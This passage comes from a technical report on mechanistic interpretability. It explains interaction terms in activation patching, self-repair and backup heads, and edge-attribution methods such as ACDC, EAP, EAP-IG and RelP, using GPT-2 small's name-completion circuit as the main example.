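interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the effect when only M carries information from the original prompt, and the pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect when every part of the model except M carries it. The interaction (INT) is the remainder, so the total effect equals PIE + PDE + INT. Denoising measures PIE, while noising measures the natural indirect effect, which equals PIE + INT. Noising alone is therefore not enough to determine how much of the measured effect is interaction.

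Names for these effects vary. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what this report calls the pure indirect effect, and Vig and colleagues followed him. In their terms, the sum of the direct and indirect effects differs from the total effect by the interaction.

A small example shows how far the sum of the direct and mediated effects can be from the total effect. A is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. B, the mediator M, copies A, and the output C takes both A and B as inputs.

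| C computes | Y(a) | Y(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | PIE | PDE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When C needs both inputs, as in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising detects B but denoising does not. The reverse is true when either input is enough, because corrupting B alone leaves A at 1, which keeps C at 1. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates to explain why the two directions of patching give different results. They compare heads that depend on one another in series to an AND gate, and redundant backup heads to an OR gate.

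Asking what share of the effect B mediates makes sense only in the third row, because in the first row the whole effect requires both routes, and in the second either route alone would produce all of it.

Measuring the direct route from A to C has the same difficulty. The path patching used to find the name-completion circuit corrupts one route on the original prompt and keeps the mediators at their original values, so by the same arithmetic it measures PDE + INT. In the "and" case, this gives the direct route a score of 1 and noising gives the mediated route a score of 1, although the total effect is also 1. In the "or" case, both routes score 0. A low score on a single path can therefore mean either that the path carries nothing or that another path carries the same information.

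### Why some pairs of prompts hide the interaction

Suppose the output is (m + b)², where m is M's contribution and b is the contribution of everything else, and both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Restoring M alone gives an output of m², and restoring everything else gives b². The interaction is the total effect minus these two separate effects, which is 2mb. Halving both m and b reduces the interaction to a quarter of its size. If the output were instead 3(m + b) + 1, the interaction would be zero however large m and b were.

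Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs, that measures how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant).

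The last step of a transformer, from the final residual stream to the logits, is close to affine because layer normalisation is its only nonlinear part. Direct contributions to the output should therefore nearly add. The effects of links between heads in the middle of the model may not add as closely, since softmax and several MLP layers may follow.

The formula also helps explain why Vig and colleagues found near-additivity for heads. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, which keeps both changes small. To test how far this holds elsewhere, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by natural and by pure indirect effect, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. In GPT-2 small it was 0.996 for a task where only one word changes between singular and plural, and 0.919 for the name-completion task when the counterfactual only swaps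 the names. With three unrelated names it fell to 0.509. Correlations were lower in larger models on the same kinds of prompt, at 0.15 for name completion in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

The result for the gender-bias task was 0.603, lower than near-additivity would suggest. This may be because most heads have effects close to zero, so small differences are enough to reorder them.

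Interaction is also rare in the artificial models that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles hand-written code into the weights of a transformer, so the right circuit is known in advance. It stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs from a public benchmark and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them, for any mediator or pair of inputs. In the other 30, interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method can therefore score well on such a benchmark without being tested on the kind of interaction that occurs in GPT-2.

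### The name-completion heads, measured both ways

Vaidvanathan and colleagues revisited the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small using 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names as the counterfactual. The table gives some of their averages in logit difference.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
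| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads, but corrupting it in an otherwise intact run worsens the model's answer by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. For head 9.6, a Name Mover, the two measures have opposite signs. Corrupting it improves the model's answer on average, so ranking heads by noising alone would place it among the most harmful in the model.

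The early heads show the opposite pattern, with almost no pure effect and a large interaction. This is largely due to the choice of prompts. A restored Induction head can pass the Name Movers information about which position to avoid, but a prompt about Alice, Tom and Susan contains no "Mary" for them to copy. That information can raise Mary's logit above John's only on the original prompt.

Both rankings therefore leave out heads that belong in the circuit. The top 26 heads by natural indirect effect include all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, but the top 26 by pure indirect effect include only one of these, head 5.5, at rank 19. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4 and 12 by pure indirect effect, but between 15 and 128 by natural indirect effect.

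Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads corrupted in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact, so no score for those heads alone can describe it. With the circuit intact, corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. With the circuit already corrupted, corrupting them too raised it by 1.08, because without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name.

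### Backup heads that take over, and those that do not

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads Backup Name Movers because each had a direct effect on the output above a small threshold once the three Name Movers were removed. They found these heads by removing a whole group at once, since noising single heads barely reveals them. The newer measurements support the idea that some of these heads compensate for the missing Name Movers, but not that all eight do.

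Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared each backup head's natural indirect effect with the Name Movers intact and with them corrupted. The backup heads do matter more when the Name Movers fail. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2, which normally harms the answer, went from −0.36 to 0.24.

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by at most 0.02. They behave like Name Movers and contribute about the same amount whether or not the main Name Movers are working. The eighth head, 9.7, gained only 0.03. The two studies used different replacement values and different measures, so the new numbers don't show that the original selection was wrong. But "backup" is a misleading name for at least three of the heads.

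A researcher cannot tell from a head's own interaction term whether it compensates for another head, because the term compares the head with everything else in the model at once. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative interaction of −0.37 but does not compensate, while head 10.2 does, with an interaction of only −0.07. To test for compensation between two heads, a researcher has to corrupt both.

Corrupting the Name Movers had the largest effect on Negative Name Mover 10.7, a head outside the backup group. Its effect rose by about 1.5, from −1.25 in the intact model to 0.27. Much of what looks like compensation by other heads may be this head no longer suppressing the correct name.

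Corrupting heads in pairs can also help to identify a chain. If corrupting two heads together causes a smaller loss than the sum of their separate losses, each head matters less once the other has failed, as one would expect if one passes its information through the other. In all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head, the joint loss was smaller than the sum, by between 0.004 and 0.503. In the greater-than circuit, the same test showed an overlap between MLP layers 1 and 2. Corrupting layer 1 caused a loss of 0.374 and corrupting layer 2 caused a loss of 0.517, but corrupting both caused a loss of 1.107, more than the sum, so each partly compensates for the other.

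A joint loss can also exceed the sum without backup. This happens with the S-Inhibition heads and the Negative Name Movers, because Negative Name Mover 10.7 does only half as much harm when S-Inhibition head 8.6 is removed. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing whether each head helps or harms the answer to begin with.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers noticed this kind of compensation well before anyone tied it to an interaction term. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured every later layer's contribution again.

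Corrupting a layer should lower the logit of the preferred answer by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if later layers rely on it. In most layers the drop was smaller than that. When the researchers knocked out attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it. In the middle of the model, the two responses together offset about 70 percent of the drop.

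Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from selected prompts to ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct contribution that does not appear as a drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and replacing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

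Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from later components. Suppose the final residual stream is (4, 3), where the first entry favours the right answer and one head supplied 1 of the 4. Layer normalisation, simplified as before, divides by the length 5, so the first entry becomes 0.8 and the head's share is 0.2. Without the head, the stream is (3, 3), with length 4.24, and the first entry becomes 0.71. The loss is only 0.09 because the remaining stream is divided by a smaller length. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect across many layers.

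They also traced the MLP part of the response to small sets of neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, removing the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neurons that offset a head's contribution vary with the text. For one head in a small model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for this repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined.

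Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads may not have developed in training specifically to replace failed heads. On other text, these heads routinely move names. They also begin to do so in the name-completion task when the researchers feed them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Perhaps any of several heads can respond to the same signal, and the earliest one usually removes it. That would not explain why Previous Token and Induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

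Direct and total effects differ in larger models too. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla 70B picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Later layers may reduce logits that are too large, but the researchers did not test this, and they also list patching artefacts as a possible explanation. A third component, head 24.18, had a far larger total effect than direct effect, because it mainly supplies other heads with the information they need to find the right letter.

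### Removing the interaction or reporting it

The argument for removing the interaction is that a component's score should describe only that component. Denoising gives such a score for single components. But on the three-name prompts, it would drop eight of the nine early heads from the circuit, even though Wang and colleagues showed by removing heads that the circuit relies on them.

Using prompts that differ very little also shrinks the interaction. When the counterfactual only swaps the names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but noising no longer ranks any of the four Induction heads in the top 26. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks and broad ones for confirming a whole circuit, which fits these results. Close agreement between noising and denoising may only mean that the prompts never engaged the mechanism.

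Accounting for every interaction is not practical either. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets of two or more, and each can have its own interaction.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is only a minor problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and even a large partial repair seldom hides one of them. They acknowledge that repair may be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts. Name completion is one such set, and repair there can go so far that head 9.6 ranks second in importance among 144 heads by one measure and 142nd by the other.

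Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue for reporting the interaction, as epidemiologists do when one cause changes the effect of another. This seems better than leaving it out. The two unpatched runs can be reused for every component, so measuring the interaction takes one more patched run per component. A large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign suggests whether to look for another component it needs or for one that can replace it.

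The number depends, however, on the counterfactual prompt and the measure. The ten independent neurons, for example, do not interact at all on the logit scale but appear to interact strongly on a ratio scale. Two of the four runs also put the model into a state that no prompt produces, which is a weakness of all patching. A single strength on an arrow is adequate where noising and denoising agree, but where they disagree, a researcher should give both figures and name the prompts and the measure that produced them.

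## Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit by picking a few receivers, testing which heads feed them, and then repeating the test one step back. Other researchers have tried to score every edge in a model, so that the result does not depend on which receivers they choose. Doing this exactly takes tens of millions of runs even in a small model, so most methods approximate the scores.

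### Counting the edges and the cost

GPT-2 small has 157 senders: the embedding (the vector each token starts with), 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The receivers are the heads, the MLP layers and the output. A head counts as three receivers, one each for its query, key and value.

GPT-2 small's layers are numbered from 0 to 11. A head in layer *l* can read from the embedding and from the 12*l* heads and *l* MLPs in earlier layers, for a total of 13*l* + 1 senders. The MLP in layer *l* can also read from the 12 heads in that layer.

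| Receiver | Edges in layer *l* | Edges in all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values of heads | 36 × (13*l* + 1) | 31,320 |
| MLP layer | 13*l* + 13 | 1,014 |
| Output | – | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

Of these edges, 28,512 run from one head to another, three for each of the 9,504 pairs of heads mentioned at the start.

Once the ordinary activations are saved, path patching as used in the name-completion study takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. If the researcher freezes the MLP layers as well as the heads, they can replace the first run with arithmetic by subtracting the sender's old output from the receiver's input and adding the new one. This leaves one run per edge and prompt, or about 32.5 million. Paths through intermediate MLP layers then no longer count as direct, as they did in the name-completion study.

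Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, considered even this to require too much compute for GPT-2 small. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did it for six tasks on GPT-2 small but not on two larger models.

### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a method that repeatedly removes edges and keeps what is left. ACDC compares predictions using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical.

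1. Start with all edges in place and go through the receivers from the output back to the first layer.
2. Take one edge into the current receiver and replace what it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt. Edges removed earlier stay replaced.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the new ones. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
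4. Repeat for the other edges into that receiver, then move to the next receiver.

The run took 8 minutes on one data-centre GPU, using 50 name-completion prompts and without separating queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. But the size of the circuit depends on τ, and the method provides no way to tell which circuit is right. Conmy and colleagues also studied a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. With τ at 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of that model's 1,377 edges, and the KL divergence was 1.2. With τ at 0.005, it kept 258 edges, and the divergence fell to 0.33.

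On name completion, a τ of 0.0575 left nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Lowering τ to about 0.004 left 443 edges. These included edges between the Negative Name Movers, which the first run had missed, but also heads outside the original circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. (The graph in this experiment had 32,923 edges. The extra 432 are three per head, probably the links from a head's own query, key and value to its output.)

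The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects which ones it keeps. Suppose a neuron computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y come from two heads and are each 0 or 1. The result is 1 if either input is 1. Both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and become 0 when ACDC removes them. If ACDC tests x first, y keeps the result at 1, so ACDC discards x. The result then depends on y, so ACDC keeps y. In the opposite order, it would keep x and discard y. When Conmy and colleagues built this case into a one-layer transformer, ACDC kept only one of the two real edges. An edge missing from an ACDC circuit may therefore be a real one that ACDC tested before its substitute.

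### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the scores together. A gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes for a small change in a number inside the network. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, produces the gradients for the whole network.

Let Y be the output measure, such as the logit difference. Let z be the sender's output on the original prompt and z′ its output on the counterfactual prompt. Patching the edge adds z′ − z to the receiver's input. If Y changes at a constant rate over that distance, then

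change in Y ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇Y

where ∇Y is the gradient of Y with respect to the receiver's input on the original prompt. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it is the edge's score. If the sender writes (2, 0) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the counterfactual one, the difference is (−2, 1). With a gradient of (0.5, 0.2), the score is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.8.

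The receiver's input is a sum, so a small change to it has the same effect whichever sender it comes from, and one gradient per receiver is enough for all the edges that enter it. For each pair of prompts, scoring all 32,491 edges therefore requires only 157 differences, one per sender, and 445 gradients. Computing these takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For 1,000 pairs, that is 3,000 passes, compared with about 32.5 million if each edge needed its own pass.

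The estimates are rough. In the Python model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in exact patching scores. Judging by the fitted line, EAP overstates effects about twofold. It still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

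### A flat gradient, and averaging along a path

EAP fails when the gradient at the original prompt poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. Suppose the receiver is a ReLU neuron whose activation adds directly to Y, and its other inputs sum to −1. The sender contributes 0 on the original prompt and 4 on the counterfactual one. Patching the edge raises the neuron's input from −1 to 3 and its activation from 0 to 3, so the exact effect is 3. But the gradient at an input of −1 is 0, because a small change would leave the activation at 0. The EAP score is therefore 4 × 0 = 0.

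EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, replaces this single gradient with an average. It runs the model on blends of the two prompts, made by mixing their embeddings in n steps, and averages the gradient over them:

score = (z′ − z)ᵀ × (1/n) Σₖ ∇Y(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′))

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and k runs from 1 to n. With n = 1, the formula is the same as EAP's. The researchers used n = 5.

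In the example, suppose the sender's output changes evenly along the path. At the five blends it is 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0, so the neuron's input is 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two. The average gradient is 0.6, so the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. With more steps, the score approaches the exact value of 3.

Whether this repair works depends on the rest of the network, because blending the embeddings changes every component, not just the sender. If the neuron's other inputs summed to −5 on the counterfactual prompt, they would cancel the sender's contribution at every blend, and the neuron's input would stay at −1. EAP-IG would then also give 0, even though patching the edge on the original prompt would still have an effect of 3.

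The averaging did matter in one real case, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. EAP missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needs, whereas EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits as the greater-than study did, by corrupting every edge outside them. EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG's circuits were also better on three other tasks. On name completion, both methods levelled off at about 60 percent, while circuits chosen by exact patching passed 80 percent.

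Finding the right components also doesn't guarantee that a circuit can perform the task. The smallest EAP circuit for name completion that included 90 percent of the hand-found components recovered 0 percent of the model's performance.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching scores than EAP's did, but its ranking of all the edges was no closer than EAP's to the exact ranking. It did better only among roughly the top 50 edges. This may be partly because EAP-IG does not measure the effect of corrupting a single edge. The table compares the methods on two small neurons whose inputs x and y are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one.

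| Neuron | Exact effect of corrupting x alone | EAP score of x | EAP-IG score of x, many steps | Edges ACDC keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + y − 1), on if both are on | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | Both |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), on if either is on | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | One |

Corrupting both inputs changes the result by −1 in each case, and EAP-IG splits this change equally between them. It therefore finds the redundant edges that exact patching of single edges misses, but it cannot distinguish cases where both inputs are required from cases where either is enough. The interaction term in the previous section makes that distinction.

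In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found another weakness in EAP-IG, which gives each blend equal weight even if the sender's output barely moves there. Suppose the sender in the first example stays at 4 for most of the path and drops to 0 only at the end. The average gradient is then close to 1 and the score close to 4, although the exact effect is still 3. Their method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves during that step, which gives 3. They prove that when separate branches simply add up, CEAP always ranks them in the order of their exact effects, while EAP-IG may not. CEAP's circuits recover about as much of the model's performance as EAP-IG's, and its choice of edges tends to vary less from one sample of prompts to another.

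### Relevance patching and circuits of single neurons

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the gradient instead of averaging it. Its backward pass treats three input-dependent quantities as constants: the divisor in layer normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which a neuron scales its input. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that multiplies an input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1.

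If the neuron in the earlier example is a GELU, its activation rises by 3.15 when the input rises from −1 to 3. The GELU curve slopes slightly downwards at −1, with a gradient of −0.08, so EAP estimates a change of 4 × (−0.08), or about −0.33, which has the wrong sign. RelP uses Φ(−1) = 0.16 as the rate and estimates 0.63, which has the right sign but is still far too small.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the RelP method and ordinary attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Both methods were used to score whole components, so these results don't show how well RelP scores edges.

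*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended RelP to single neurons and the edges between them. Many researchers have assumed that single neurons are a poor unit for circuits, because one concept may be spread over many neurons, and therefore train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activations in terms of rarely active features.

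The new study tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence that require subject-verb agreement. For each kind, the researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. They then kept only the top-ranked neurons active, set the rest to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

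Two choices account for this result. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before the MLP layer mixes them into the vector it writes to the residual stream, whereas earlier comparisons had used the entries of that vector. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap, with one backward pass instead of ten. The attention heads kept working normally in this test, so the 200 neurons do not fully explain how the model chooses the verb.

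Single neurons can have large effects. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions tested, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The edges were much less sparse. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which form up to about 500,000 pairs, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 edges to preserve over 80 percent of the preference. (They call this 10 percent of the candidates, but by their own count of pairs it is at least 20 percent.) They measured the direct effect of one neuron on another by blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between, and the total effect by letting the gradient through. With the same number of edges, circuits built from direct effects preserved more of the behaviour than circuits built from total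 effects.

### What an edge score measures

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all measure or estimate how the output changes when one receiver gets a different signal from one sender. The step from sender to receiver is direct, since the other components between them do not respond to the change. The rest of the route to the output is indirect because the receiver's altered activation passes through every later head and MLP layer. The gradient at the receiver's input combines the effects of all these routes.

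Suppose a sender raises a receiver's activation by 2. Each unit of that activation directly adds 0.5 to the logit difference and indirectly subtracts 0.2 through a later head that reads the receiver. The edge's score is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. If the later head subtracted 0.5 per unit instead, the score would be 0, even though the sender, the receiver and the link between them would be unchanged.

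A real edge can also score zero because the sender writes the same vector on both prompts, the receiver is at a flat point, or another edge carries the same information. Scores from the name-completion circuit suggest that this matters in practice. Syed and colleagues grouped EAP scores by the kind of head each edge starts from. Edges from the Name Movers had mostly negative scores, as expected, since corrupting those edges hurts the answer. Scores for edges from the Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition heads centred on zero, even though path patching had shown that the circuit depends on those heads.

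The neuron study starts instead with the sender's effect on the receiving neuron's own activation, which is closer to a measure of whether the two neurons are connected. But to choose edges, it converts this effect to a share of the receiver's activation and multiplies that share by the receiver's score for the output. It therefore also leaves out strong links into neurons that don't affect the verb. For all of these methods, a low score is a good reason to leave an edge out of the circuit for one task and one pair of prompts, but it is weak evidence that the sender does not influence the receiver.

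## Tracing the signals that make one head attend where it does

An edge score based on the model's output can miss a connection because of what happens after the receiver. For attention heads, researchers can avoid this by measuring at the receiver instead, to find which earlier components raised its attention to a particular token. Attention scores are products of two sums, so one ordinary run of the model provides nearly all the information needed to find these components.

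### A score as a sum over senders

The score that a head at token i gives to token j is the product of i's query and j's key. Leaving out the constants that some models add to both, this gives

score = (xᵢᵀ W_Q)(W_Kᵀ xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ Ω xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two tokens, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and Ω is their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Since xᵢ is the sum of the outputs o that earlier components wrote at token i, the score is also a sum, with one term oᵀ Ω xⱼ for each output. The key side splits in the same way, and each side's terms add up to the whole score by themselves.

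Suppose the residual stream at each token has two entries, and Ω multiplies the two tokens' first entries together with weight 2 and their second entries with weight 1. At the token "to", sender A writes (1, 3) and sender B writes (2, −3), so the stream is (3, 0). At "Mary", the stream is (2, 4). The score is 2 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 × 4 = 12, and it splits as follows.

| Sender at "to" | Through the first entry | Through the second entry | Total |
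|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 3) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| B: (2, −3) | 8 | −12 | −4 |
| Both | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Layer normalisation complicates this, because its divisor depends on all the senders together. The usual solution is to divide each sender's output by the divisor from the actual run, so that the terms still sum to the score. If the divisor is the length of the stream at "to", which is 3, A's term is 16/3, or 5.33. But removing A would change the length to 3.61, so the score would fall by only 5.11.

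The calculation is direct logit attribution applied to an attention score instead of a logit, and it likewise compares a sender's output with zero.

### What the weights alone reveal

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for connections in GPT-2 small without running it. They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

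W₁ is the matrix that maps the sender's input to its output, W₂ is the matrix through which the receiver reads (such as Ω), and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the sender writes mainly in directions that the receiver reads. In GPT-2 small, however, pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues got clearer results by splitting each head's matrix with the singular value decomposition. This expresses the matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction and writes along one direction with a strength called its singular value. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components. If they are equally strong and the receiver reads only the direction that one of them writes, the composition score is 1/8 for the whole head but 1 for that component.

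In the real model, one component of S-Inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average component when paired with Name Mover 9.9. To test such components, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights and measured how much more 9.9 attended to the right name than to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring component from a single S-Inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent, though deleting head 7.3's had little effect. When they kept only the top-scoring component of each S-Inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only each head's strongest component instead, it fell to 0.04, so a component's strength is a poor guide to whether the receiving head uses it.

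Weights show what one head could send another, but finding out what it sent requires running the model. The weights alone can therefore miss a real link or highlight one that has little effect on a given task. No component stood out in the weights between Previous Token head 4.11 and the keys of Induction head 5.5, although path patching had found that link. Conversely, the component with the highest score for head 9.9 belongs to head 8.3, but deleting it changed the attention difference on name-completion prompts by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, head 8.3 often attends to a word that could plausibly come next. Adding a large multiple of its output direction raised 9.9's attention to that word from 9 to 12 percent on average, but not consistently, so the link may matter on other text.

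*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a small model's attention weights into finer subcomponents, but does not yet cover interactions between attention layers.

### Keeping the few directions that matter

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combined the weights with the activations from a run. They apply the singular value decomposition to Ω, which splits a score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms:

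score = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

For each k, uₖ is a direction on the query side, vₖ is the matching direction on the key side, and σₖ is the singular value. The kth term is large only if the query token's residual stream has a large component along uₖ and the key token's has a large component along vₖ.

To separate signal from noise, the researchers discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 10, 6, 1, −2 and −5, the score is 10, and the rule discards the last four because they sum to 0. On name-completion prompts, the rule usually kept 20 terms or fewer, often only two or three. Scores were also sparse on 256 snippets of unrelated text.

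The number of directions each head uses fits its function. Previous Token head 4.11 mostly uses one direction, which seems to be enough to recognise an adjacent token. Head 8.6 regularly uses about six. Duplicate Token head 3.0 uses many, as expected for a head that checks whether two tokens are identical.

The researchers then measure how much each earlier head wrote along the kept directions, weighting each direction by √σₖ to divide its strength equally between the query and key sides. This measurement only estimates each head's effect on the score, because it ignores how strongly the other token's stream points along each direction.

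In the two-sender example, the directions are the two entries, and the rule keeps only the first. B then contributes twice as much as A. Removing all of A's output would lower the score from 12 to −4, while removing all of B's would raise it to 16. The rule ignores the second entry because the senders cancel there, but removing either sender would end that cancellation. A filtered contribution therefore describes the signal that remained in the sum, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the whole sender.

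The filter helped on the real circuit. Without it, many heads seemed to contribute to the Name Movers' queries, and the S-Inhibition heads did not stand out. With it, S-Inhibition head 8.6 stood out for Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0, and S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 stood out for 9.9.

### The communication graph for name completion

To build a graph, Franco and Crovella started with the three Name Movers and traced back from any head that put more than half its attention on one token. They ignored attention to the first token, where heads tend to attend when they are otherwise inactive. For both the attending token and the attended token, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70 percent of the contributions, then repeated this from those heads. They did this for 256 prompts and dropped edges that appeared fewer than 65 times.

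The graph partly overlaps with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. Its most frequent edges connect 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads from the original circuit that could appear in a trace from the Name Movers. The other ten heads in the graph may be errors or real parts of the mechanism that path patching missed. Head 2.8, which is not in the original circuit, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Removing its signals to later heads affected the model's performance, so it is probably not an error.

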